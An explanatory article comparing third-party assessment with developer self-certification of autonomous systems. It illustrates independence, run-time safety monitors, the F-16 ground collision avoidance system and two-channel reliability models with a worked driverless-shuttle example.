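# Third-party assurance of autonomous systems compared with developer self-certification

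## What independence means in the assurance of autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, such as a driverless car, delivery drone, warehouse robot or software agent. Assurance is the work of producing evidence that such a system is safe enough to use and judging whether that evidence is sound. In self-certification, the developer makes this judgement and declares that its own system meets the requirements. Third-party assessment leaves the judgement to a body that neither built the system nor is buying it. People disagree about when self-certification is enough, partly because they mean different things by "independent".

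*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) counts a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is blurred. For example, a mobile robot may plan its own path while a remote operator chooses the destination. Autonomous systems are hard to assure because nobody can specify in advance every situation they will meet. *Autonomous System V&V*, an undated set of slides by Chizek, an engineer and product safety officer, lists the difficulties. Road conditions combine in too many ways for a written specification to cover. The software may respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again, and a learning update may invalidate earlier tests.

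### The planner, the monitor and the assessor

A driverless shuttle might carry visitors between a railway station and a hospital. Its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its maker intends it to work, is a fixed two-kilometre route, in daylight, at no more than 25 kilometres an hour. Software called the planner decides what the shuttle does next, such as waiting for a cyclist or edging round a parked van. The planner may well rely on machine learning and be too complicated for anyone to check line by line, so the maker may add a monitor, a separate and much simpler component that checks each action the planner proposes and can block or replace it. If the planner proposes a speed from which the shuttle could not stop short of the nearest obstacle, the monitor brakes instead. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. It keeps a system safe with a monitor and a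 simple backup instead of a proof that the planner is safe.

Here, "independent" can describe a monitor or an assessor. A monitor is independent of the planner to the degree that the two share no code, sensors, hardware or design assumptions. If both read the same camera, low sun can blind them at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail together for one shared reason. An assessor is independent of the developer to the degree that the developer cannot influence the verdict through salary, fees or the chain of command. The monitor's independence depends on engineering design, and the assessor's on organisation, money and sometimes law. A system can have one kind of independence without the other, as four versions of the shuttle show.

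| | The developer judges the shuttle | An outside assessor judges the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner with a separate monitor** | The maker builds a monitor, tests it and declares the shuttle safe | An outside body examines the planner, the monitor and the separation between them |
| **Planner alone** | The maker declares the shuttle safe on the strength of its own road tests | An outside body tests the shuttle and reviews the maker's records, but nothing on board can overrule the planner |

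When a developer certifies its own monitor, the same people who built it decide whether it is separate from the planner. Even if their engineering is excellent, an assumption they share, such as that nobody ever lies down in the road, can enter both components and go unnoticed in the review. If an outsider assesses a shuttle that has no monitor, the assessment may be honest and competent, but it happens before the shuttle enters service, and nothing will catch the planner's errors after that.

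Some engineers want both an outside certifier and an on-board monitor. Chizek lists separate requirements for a "trusted autonomous system": certification or its equivalent by an independent third party, a level of integrity that matches the risk, dependability, and assurance at design time and at run time. Chizek gives no argument for requiring an outside certifier, and the same slides describe how American car makers certify their own vehicles.

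### The vocabulary of assurance

Most of the technical work is verification or validation, terms that even specialists mix up. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) takes its definitions from Standard 1012 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Verification provides objective evidence that a product conforms to its requirements, and validation provides evidence that it solves the right problem and serves its intended use. If the shuttle's requirements include full braking within half a second of detecting an obstacle, engineers verify the shuttle by timing its brakes. They validate it by finding out whether such hard braking suits hospital visitors, some of whom are standing with a walking stick. Chizek's slides define both terms correctly but put the question "Did we build the right system?" beside verification, when it belongs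 to validation.

NASA's analysts ask whether any piece of software will do what it should, avoid doing what it should not, and respond as expected under adverse conditions. Testing against written requirements can largely establish whether the shuttle halts at its stops, but it is much less useful for finding misbehaviour that nobody thought to write a requirement about.

This is one reason developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. For the shuttle, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on the hospital route in daylight. Narrower claims about detecting pedestrians, braking and coping with a failed sensor would support it, each based on tests, analysis or operating records. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces this definition, as it appears in the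 autonomous-vehicle standard UL 4600, to the British defence standard 00-56. It also points out that in UL 4600 "safe" means having an acceptable risk as the safety case defines it. So whoever writes the case also defines "safe", and must then show that the vehicle meets that definition. This freedom suits a technology whose designs are still changing, but it also means that much depends on whoever reviews the case critically.

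There are established terms for who that reader is. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes the first party (generally the supplier or manufacturer), the second party (generally the purchaser or user), the third party (an independent entity with no interest in transactions between those two) and the government. The hospital that buys the shuttle is therefore a second party, and its own trials, however strict, do not count as third-party assessment. Standards Portal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, uses the same divisions and gives "supplier's declaration of conformity" as the formal name for a maker's own assurance. When ISO (2020), the international standards organisation, revised its vocabulary for this field, it added separate entries for "impartiality" and "independence", so being fair and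 being separate are no longer treated as the same idea.

Under type approval, a public authority approves a design before the manufacturer may sell it. Under delegated certification, a regulator lets the manufacturer's own staff make findings on its behalf, so much of the checking happens in-house even though the approval is public. Fisher and colleagues define certification as a determination by an independent body that a system complies with regulations. On that definition, "self-certification" is close to a contradiction in terms, and a reader who sees the word "certified" has to find out who did the certifying.

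Testing a system is also a separate job from deciding whether to approve it. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) proposes an approval procedure in which an applicant presents the vehicle, an assessor tests it and advises, and an authority sets the requirements and makes the decision. The assessor must be independent of both the applicant and the authority. Under United Nations vehicle rules, this assessor is called a "technical service". The paper observes that in the United States, one organisation often acts as both applicant and assessor.

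Even when the assessor is separate from the maker, it relies on the maker for evidence. De Gelder and Op den Camp assume that a maker will not hand over a working model of its vehicle or its detailed results. The maker therefore runs most of the tests, many of them in simulation, and reports only a grade for each one (fail, acceptable, fair or good). The assessor then runs a limited number of physical tests: those for which the maker gave no result, those whose results look inconsistent, and some spot checks. The scheme is a proposal with a hypothetical worked example, but it illustrates how a third party could assess a vehicle without inspecting everything.

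### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The fullest account of what separates a checker from a developer comes from software engineering. An annex to the 2004 edition of Standard 1012, from IEEE (2005), breaks independence into three parameters. (The current edition, from IEEE (2025), covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.)

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. They use their own test tools where they can. If they must share a tool with the developers, such as a simulator, they test it first, because a faulty tool can hide the same error from both teams, which is a form of common-cause failure.

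Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers is responsible for the checking. The checkers choose what to examine, which methods to use and when to do the work. They send their findings to the developers and the managers at the same time, without needing the developers' prior approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. Without it, a developer in a hurry can prevent an unwelcome finding by moving the money elsewhere before the analysis is finished.

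IEEE grades five common arrangements on each parameter.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the main contractor running the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
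| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working beside the builders and checking that they follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE pairs the classical arrangement with the highest of its four integrity levels, where an error could kill people or make a mission fail, and the modified arrangement with the level below. A shuttle error that could kill a pedestrian falls in one of those top two levels.

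The grades are less firm than they look in the table. In the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on the software of NASA's Space Shuttle, a committee used the same three parameters and judged the modified arrangement more harshly. IEEE credits it with financial independence because the checkers have a separate budget, but the committee pointed out that the checkers take both their direction and their funding from the same organisation as the developers. The committee also described the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center, which was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but was not financially independent because the programme funded part of its checking.

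Air Force representatives told the committee that independent checkers had found errors that everyone else would have overlooked, and that the mere presence of a capable team gave developers a reason to take care. But they also said that the farther the checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could act on them. These accounts come from a customer that believed in the practice, and the chapter gives no figures to support them. IEEE's annex classifies arrangements for independent checking but does not measure how many faults each one catches.

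### The ISO 26262 levels and Koopman's objection

Car makers have a shorter scale. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls for reviews, audits and assessments of safety work and assigns each a level of independence from I0 to I3. 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a trade article on the 2018 edition, explains the levels:

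- I0: the check is advisable, and if the company carries it out, someone other than the author of the work should do it.
- I1: someone other than the author should carry out the check.
- I2: the checker comes from a different team and reports to a different immediate superior.
- I3: the checker comes from a different department or organisation, independent of the author's in management, resources and the authority to release the product.

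The standard requires more separation for functions that carry greater risk, but a company can satisfy even I3 without involving anyone from outside. For the shuttle, I3 might mean that the company's own quality department reviews the planner team's safety case. Both departments would still have the same chief executive and be affected by the same share price and launch date.

In *Independence and Safety*, Philip Koopman calls the ISO levels a start, but says they assume a traditional car company and leave out what happens when higher management itself goes wrong. Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, so he has a stake in the comparison. His own definition, which does not mention departments, is that a safety review is independent if the reviewers are technically competent to perform it and have no substantive incentive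 to reach a particular outcome, beyond the obligation to exercise sound professional judgement.

The definition includes competence because a company that wants approval may pick a reviewer who lacks the expertise to challenge it. Technical experts can easily give an explanation that a less expert reviewer cannot fault. Koopman's example is a review board whose members know operations and system safety well but have only shallow knowledge of machine learning. Such a board could meet I3 for the shuttle and have nothing useful to say about its planner.

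Koopman imagines a reviewer who works directly for the head of engineering. The head will get a large bonus if the launch is on time, and threatens to fire the reviewer and ruin their reputation if they refuse to sign. I3 would rule out that reporting line. It would not rule out conflicts of interest that don't appear on an organisation chart, such as Koopman's case of a reviewer with a few million dollars in stock options that become worthless if a "no" delays deployment, or a close friendship between the reviewer and the engineer under review.

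This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, without supporting data. The example of the threatened reviewer also involves more pressure than most people ever face, as Koopman acknowledges in a note, though he adds that a small fraction of it would probably be enough to compromise a reviewer. The same reasoning applies to external assessors. Koopman warns that a consultancy loses its independence if it helps a company prepare for an assessment and then carries it out. The concern could extend to an outside firm that hopes for next year's contract. Under Koopman's definition, an external assessor may not be independent, while an internal one could be, at least in principle.

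### What UL 4600 asks of an assessor

UL 4600 turns much of that definition into requirements. Underwriters Laboratories, a US standards organisation, published it in April 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced that the third edition added trucks. The standard does not prescribe particular sensors or tests. "We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Most of the first edition's 281 pages list things a developer might forget, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

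A developer shows conformity with UL 4600 through self-assessment and independent assessment. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which a principal contributor to the standard last updated in 2021, experts within the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment of the safety case, including whether the engineering is sound. The independent assessor has a narrower job, which is mainly to audit whether the case is complete and whether its parts trace to one another. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* lists external versus independent assessment among the topics since revised in the 2022 edition, though the 2023 edition still pairs self-assessment with independent assessment.

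According to Koopman's summary, assessors must disclose potential conflicts of interest and the basis for claiming technical competence. They must have had no part in the engineering, and their management chain must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, an external body must also accredit their independence. Mobility Engineering reported in 2020 that an assessor may be an employee of the developer, although Koopman encouraged developers to bring in a third party such as the testing firms TÜV and Intertek. If the current edition still allows this, one of the shuttle maker's own staff could sign off its safety case, provided that an outside body had accredited that person's independence.

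The public may not learn the result of an assessment. The company receives no special certificate, and Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room." The standard does not require a developer to show its safety case to anyone outside the company, and the assessment report records how far the developer met the requirements but not the contents of the case.

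Koopman also considers what happens when the assessor's finding is negative. The company may put the opinion in writing or keep it verbal to avoid a paper trail. It may treat the finding as a veto, as a list of repairs to finish before launch, or as advice that senior managers regularly ignore. He proposes that the company's stakeholders require a positive independent assessment before any release. Managers under pressure to meet a launch date would then also be under pressure to pass the assessment, and could cite the requirement to explain a delay.

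## How a separate safety monitor works

An internal or external assessor may find that nobody can fully verify the shuttle's planner. With run-time assurance, the assessor can instead examine the few simple components that keep the shuttle out of danger whatever the planner proposes. This helps only if those components work separately from the planner, which is much harder to achieve than to claim.

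### Planner, monitor, backup and switch

The basic design adds a monitor, a backup controller and a switch to the planner. The monitor runs its checks several times a second. The backup is simple enough for engineers to verify and can do only a few things, such as brake in lane or hover. The switch passes either the planner's command or the backup's to the brakes and steering. Most of the time the planner's commands go through unchanged.

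The monitor has to act before the vehicle breaks a safety rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it has broken no rule, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that currently break no rule from a smaller set in which the controls can still prevent a breach. The monitor must switch to the backup before the vehicle leaves the smaller set.

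The monitor needs a separate rule for returning control to the planner. If the planner regained control as soon as the danger passed, it might steer back into it, and the system would switch repeatedly between planner and backup, which engineers call chattering. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, defines the rules for switching in both directions. Its monitor runs at a fixed interval. While the planner is in control, the monitor computes every state the robot could reach within two intervals under any commands, and it switches to the backup if any of those states is unsafe. It checks two intervals ahead so that the backup can act before the robot can leave the safe region.

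The planner gets control back only when the robot has reached an inner region, from which no command could make it unsafe within two intervals. The programmer chooses the region's size. A smaller region leaves the slow backup in charge for longer, while a larger one makes chattering more likely.

The bluntest form of run-time assurance, a switch, replaces the planner's command entirely. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that change the command only as much as safety requires. On the shuttle, a filter might cut a proposed speed from 15 metres per second to 8, where a switch would stop the vehicle.

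### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea of a separate safety monitor to 1998, when Seto and colleagues proposed the "Simplex architecture" for control systems. In 2001 Lui Sha applied it to aircraft, with a high-assurance controller protecting a high-performance one, and called this "using simplicity to control complexity". A 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory named the approach run-time assurance. In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM International turned it into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. Simplex remains the usual starting point. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, build their run-time layer on it for vehicles and drones that use large language and vision models.

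F3269 covers functions that a maker cannot certify in the usual way because they are too complex or lack the paperwork that aviation rules require for each piece of software. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include members of the group revising the standard, describe the draft of its second edition. The draft adds an "input manager", which checks incoming data for consistency before the monitor uses them. It also requires the monitor, switch and backup to meet the level of assurance that the planner's job would have required. If that job calls for level A, the strictest in aviation, the maker must build these components to level A, which is feasible because they are small.

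The draft also requires the maker to have, at every operating point, a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the maker has to develop it or forbid operation there. For the shuttle, if the monitor's radar is unreliable in heavy rain, then heavy rain falls outside the operational design domain, however well the planner copes.

In return, the maker can change the planner. One stated goal of the revision is to allow upgrades to the uncertified function after the first certification with as little rework as possible. Similarly, Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers need not repeat the verification when the planner changes, because the proof never relied on the planner. But they add that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the planner itself. A bad planner would make the shuttle brake repeatedly, and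 the backup would have to work each time.

### The shuttle's switching distance

Suppose the hospital wants a faster service along a main road, at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) instead of the original 25 kilometres an hour. The monitor's rule is that the shuttle must always be able to stop short of the nearest obstacle. The distance at which it has to call in the backup has four parts:

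- The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the shuttle covers 15 × 0.2 = 3 metres in that time.
- Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres, so the shuttle needs 21.75 metres to stop.
- The monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds. The shuttle may cross the limit just after a check and travel 1.5 metres before the next one.
- The sensor may overstate the distance by up to 1 metre.

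Together these make 24.25 metres. Each part of the margin is needed. If the sensor reads 24.3 metres when the true distance is 23.3, the check passes, and by the next check the obstacle is 21.8 metres away. The backup then brakes, and the shuttle stops five centimetres short of the obstacle.

| Conditions | Brake delay | Braking | Checking interval | Sensor error | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
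| 25 km/h, dry road | 1.4 m | 4.0 m | 0.7 m | 1.0 m | 7.1 m |
| 54 km/h, dry road | 3.0 m | 18.75 m | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 24.25 m |
| 54 km/h, wet road, half the braking force | 3.0 m | 37.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 43.0 m |

This calculation assumes a steady speed until the brakes take effect. A planner that could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during those last 0.3 seconds would raise the dry-road figure to almost 26 metres, which is why SOTER's monitor accounts for every possible command.

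Engineers can prove that rules of this kind are correct. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA used theorem-proving software to do this for one drone following another. They assumed nothing about the follower's planner except limits on its speed. Their switching condition includes the checking interval, and they found in the proof that this interval must not exceed the time the follower needs to brake from its top speed to its lowest. Handing control back required an additional condition and its own proof.

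Such a proof covers only the model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs enough from it. If the maker sets the monitor for a dry road and the road is wet, a shuttle that starts braking at the last permitted moment will still be doing 10.6 metres per second (38 kilometres an hour) when it reaches the obstacle. If the maker used the wet-road distance all year, the shuttle would brake on dry days for cyclists who were about to clear the road with plenty of room.

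### A monitor that relies on the planner's perception

Suppose a pedestrian in a pale coat is 40 metres ahead of the shuttle, against a pale concrete wall, and the planner's camera software fails to detect them. To save money, the maker has the monitor take its list of obstacles from the same software, so the nearest object on the list is a parked van 200 metres away. Ten times a second, the monitor compares the distance to the van with 24.25 metres and approves the planner's command, so the shuttle hits the pedestrian at full speed.

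The monitor's code is correct. A formal proof of it would succeed because the proof would assume that the list of obstacles is complete. If the monitor had its own radar, its measured distance to the pedestrian would fall by 1.5 metres at each check, from 40 metres to 25 and then 23.5. The backup would brake at 23.5 metres, and if the readings were accurate, the shuttle would stop 1.75 metres short of them.

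Much of the research relies on the monitor receiving accurate information. Desai and colleagues assume that the software estimating their drone's position and speed is trustworthy, that every obstacle is stationary and known in advance, and that there is no wind. Zheng and colleagues point out that sensor noise and perception errors carry over into the structured description of the scene that a monitor checks.

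*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a system that Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, built for an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network guides the steering by estimating from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Three monitors make their own estimates of this distance by conventional means. One uses GPS velocity, another finds the painted line in an image with ordinary edge detection, and the third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors. The system uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Stopping on a runway is not always safe, so the slow command shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate.

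The team deliberately trained the network badly to provoke errors. One version learned only from morning images and then taxied the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another learned only from afternoon images and taxied it at noon. In the monitored runs with both networks, the system intervened to keep the aircraft within its safety limits. The team also ran the morning-trained network without monitoring for comparison. According to Assured Autonomy, the website of the research programme that funded part of the work, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The demonstration consisted of a few runs against a defect the team chose, with no count of missed errors or unnecessary halts.

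The separation in this design is also only partial. The edge-detection monitor depends on camera images, as the network does. Its estimate resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of those two estimates, so a misread line could affect all three monitors. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) combines a monitoring architecture with statistical analysis of the network for the same task.

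Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they guard. Conventional software can easily find a painted line, but recognising a pedestrian is harder, and a monitor that tried to do it might need its own neural network. The shuttle's monitor avoids the problem by checking only whether something solid is ahead, so it will also brake unnecessarily for a drifting cardboard box.

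### Authority, timing and testing

Separate sensing does not help if the monitor cannot overrule the planner. In the F3269 design, the planner's commands reach the aircraft only through the switch. A monitor cannot overrule the planner if it only sends warnings or if the planner can change the monitor's limits. On the shuttle, an assessor would trace the wiring from the monitor to the brakes and look for any way the planner could bypass or disable the monitor.

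The backup must also act in time, and the SOTER simulations show how it can fail to do so even when everything else works. Desai and colleagues simulated a drone patrolling a small city and separately protected its low-level flying, battery and route planner. They planted bugs in the route planner that sometimes led the drone through obstacles. On a short test circuit, the drone took 10 seconds with the unprotected flight controller, 24 seconds with the backup alone, and 14 seconds with the two combined. The unprotected controller could collide with things.

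The fully protected drone then flew for 104 simulated hours, covering about 1,500 kilometres. A backup took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, and the high-performance software stayed in control more than 96 per cent of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, roughly once every three hours. In each crash the monitor had triggered the switch to the backup, but the computer did not run the backup soon enough.

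If the 34 crashes are separate from the 109 successes, as the wording suggests, the backup acted too late in nearly one emergency in four. The safety proof assumed that the backup would always run on schedule, but the test computer's ordinary operating system did not guarantee this. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system, which does guarantee when programs run, would have prevented the crashes, but they left that for later work. They did not fly the same 104 hours without protection, so the simulations do not show how many crashes the design prevented overall.

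*Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes two safeguards that protect a drone from unsafe and late commands. The first replaces any command that would take the drone outside a virtual fence. The second is a small piece of verified code that runs just before the deadline if no command has arrived, and orders the drone to hover. Tests showed that the second was necessary, because the first relied on general-purpose proof software and the team could not guarantee how long that software would take. When it overran, the second safeguard kept the drone inside the fence. The designer must also decide whether the drone should obey a command that arrives late, since it was calculated from old sensor readings.

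The maker should test the monitor without the planner. If testers put a dummy in the road and run the complete shuttle, a competent planner will stop before the monitor needs to intervene. A better test replaces the planner with a script that always proposes driving on at 15 metres per second, so that only the monitor and the backup can prevent a collision. De Niza and colleagues did something similar when they had a person steer their drone with an Xbox controller, as a stand-in for a learning algorithm whose behaviour nobody can model in advance.

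This kind of test suits an outside assessor. De Gelder and Op den Camp assumed that a maker would not hand over a working model of its vehicle. An assessor can test the monitor this way without the planner, and the result remains valid when the maker updates the planner, provided that the monitor, backup, brakes and sensors stay the same.

### Hazards that no rule covers

A monitor enforces the rules people have written for it. Suppose the shuttle's rule defines a stationary vehicle as safe. The monitor may then stop the shuttle across the hospital's ambulance entrance, or on a level crossing, exactly as specified. Verification would find no fault because the monitor meets its requirement, so only validation could find the error in the rule.

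Backups rest on similar assumptions. The draft of F3269 includes the example of a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center, whose backup ends the flight if the drone crosses a virtual boundary. This is reasonable over empty land, and the boundary is meant to keep the drone away from populated areas, but the same backup would be a hazard over a town.

Each danger also needs its own rule. SOTER's obstacle protection would let a drone fly on until its battery died, so Desai and colleagues built a separate module that lands it while enough charge remains. The shuttle's monitor checks only the distance to obstacles, so it would not intervene if the planner drove through a red light on an empty road or pulled away with a passenger's coat caught in the door. Someone has to anticipate such dangers, and an assessor from outside the team may help with that more than better engineering would.

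A monitor cannot check for some dangers while the system is running, even if they are easy to name. Zheng and colleagues list properties that depend on hidden physical conditions, future behaviour or information the system lacks while running, and others that take too long to compute. For example, a radar reading cannot show whether a child on the pavement is about to step out. The maker can only use a cruder rule, such as a lower speed near pavements. Even a crude rule can be hard to write for software agents built on language models, because their actions have no equivalent of a stopping distance.

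### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The monitor with the longest service record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, overrules human pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it to prevent jets from flying into the ground, which accounted for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths, according to the laboratory's article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The laboratory explains that the system locates the jet by GPS and compares its path with a stored digital map of the terrain. It does not depend on what the pilot sees or does, so it works when the pilot is disoriented or unconscious.

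In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted three times for the student to recover. During the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

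Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, who gave the figure on 2 December 2026 when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s (JNS, *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). Lockheed Martin's own page, *Auto GCAS*, also lists 12 saves. There is one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the jets had two people on board.

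Nuisance activations were the main design problem. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a system that pulled the jet up whenever it neared the ground would get in their way and might tempt them to switch it off. Airman magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives the requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. In practice, the system waits as long as possible. In its first save, after installation began in 2014, it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack, and the jet recovered just over 500 feet up. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the programme's manager as saying that this happened "at the very last possible second".

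The height at which the system acts depends on the dive. A faster or steeper dive needs more room, just as the shuttle's switching distance grows with its speed. Popular Science reported two saves of unconscious pilots in 2020, in which the system acted at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Pilots can also override the system, according to Defence Blog. The pilot here has the role of the shuttle's planner, but the shuttle's maker should not let its planning software override the monitor.

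The organisations that publish the running totals of saves helped to develop the system. Counting a save also requires a judgement that the jet would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy in the Arizona case. The Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving both pilots in the two 2020 incidents, but noted that they regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The totals are published without flight hours, the number of crashes the system failed to prevent or the number of unwanted activations, so they do not give a success rate.

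Air forces evidently find the record persuasive. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy was about to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Taiwan decided to speed up its installation after an F-16 without the system disappeared in January. Chin's (2026) report on that decision, *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems*, quotes a Taiwanese general as saying that parts of the US fleet also still lack it.

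The F-16's monitor also has an easier job than the shuttle's. Its rule, to avoid hitting the ground, is simple and undisputed, and the terrain stays where the map shows it, whereas pedestrians move. The system guards only against collisions with the ground, and the US Air Force has had to develop a separate one to keep its fighters from hitting each other.

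## How much reliability a separate monitor adds

A new shuttle has no service record like the F-16's. Before it enters service, an assessor wants to know its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when a randomly chosen situation calls on it. Suppose the planner mishandles one dangerous situation in 1,000 and the monitor also misses one in 1,000. Reliability theorists have shown why multiplying these two figures doesn't establish that both fail together once in a million. They have also shown that a different multiplication is valid if the monitor is simple enough.

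### The two protection systems at Sizewell B

Assessors faced this problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the station's two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired, has no software and does much less.

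The primary system originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, a later study showed that one failure in 1,000 would still leave a tolerable risk, and the British nuclear inspectorate accepted that figure. They also report that 99 per cent confidence in one failure per 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure, because a system that really failed once in 1,000 would have only a 1 per cent chance of getting through that many. One in 10,000 requires 46,000. Testers completed a trial of this kind on the primary system, but one in a million would take 4.6 million demands, which is why it is appealing to build two systems with modest reliability targets and multiply their failure probabilities.

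### Why the two failure rates do not multiply

Suppose 1 per cent of the situations the shuttle meets are hard, such as a pedestrian against low sun on a wet road. The planner and the monitor each fail in 10 per cent of the hard situations and never in the others, so each fails once in 1,000 situations overall. Both fail in 1 per cent × 10 per cent × 10 per cent of situations, or once in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as the once in a million expected if their failures were independent across all situations. If the planner has failed, the situation must be a hard one, so the monitor's chance of failing too is 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

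The general formula uses a "difficulty function" for each channel, as engineers call each of two systems doing the same protective job. For every possible situation, the function gives the probability that a channel developed in a particular way would fail in it. If pA and pB are the two channels' average failure probabilities, then:

probability that both fail = pA × pB + covariance of the two difficulty functions

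The covariance measures how strongly situations that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. In the example, pA × pB is 0.000001 and the covariance is 0.000099, so shared difficulty accounts for 99 per cent of the joint failures.

Eckhardt and Lee published the first version of this model in 1985, for two programs that separate teams develop using the same methods. In their model, the covariance is never negative, and it is zero only if every situation is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams using different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, and found that this difference reduces the probability of joint failure. With different methods, the covariance can be negative. If the shuttle's camera failed only in low sun and its radar only in heavy rain, and the two conditions never coincided, the two channels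 would never fail together. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

A second program may add little reliability. In a small example with five possible situations and four possible programs, a single program fails with probability 0.0058 and a pair with probability 0.0037, so the second program prevents only about a third of the failures. If the two programs failed independently, the pair would fail with probability about 0.00003. Experiments in which separate teams wrote the same program have confirmed that the programs' failures tend to coincide.

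Estimating the covariance would take many programs written to the same specification, but a real project has only one for each channel. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) describes a workaround some people have tried, in which the developer deliberately overstates each channel's failure rate and argues that the product must then be pessimistic. But nobody knows whether the overstatement is large enough to cover the unknown dependence between the channels' failures. In the shuttle example, it would have to cover a factor of a hundred.

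### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby changed the question they asked about the second channel. Channel A is complex and will fail sometimes, so the assessor estimates how often. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may contain no fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. For B, the assessor estimates the probability that this is untrue, which means that at least one situation exists in which B would fail. The result is:

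probability that the system fails ≤ (probability that A fails) × (probability that B is imperfect)

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. These two events are independent once their probabilities are known, so the assessor can multiply the probabilities.

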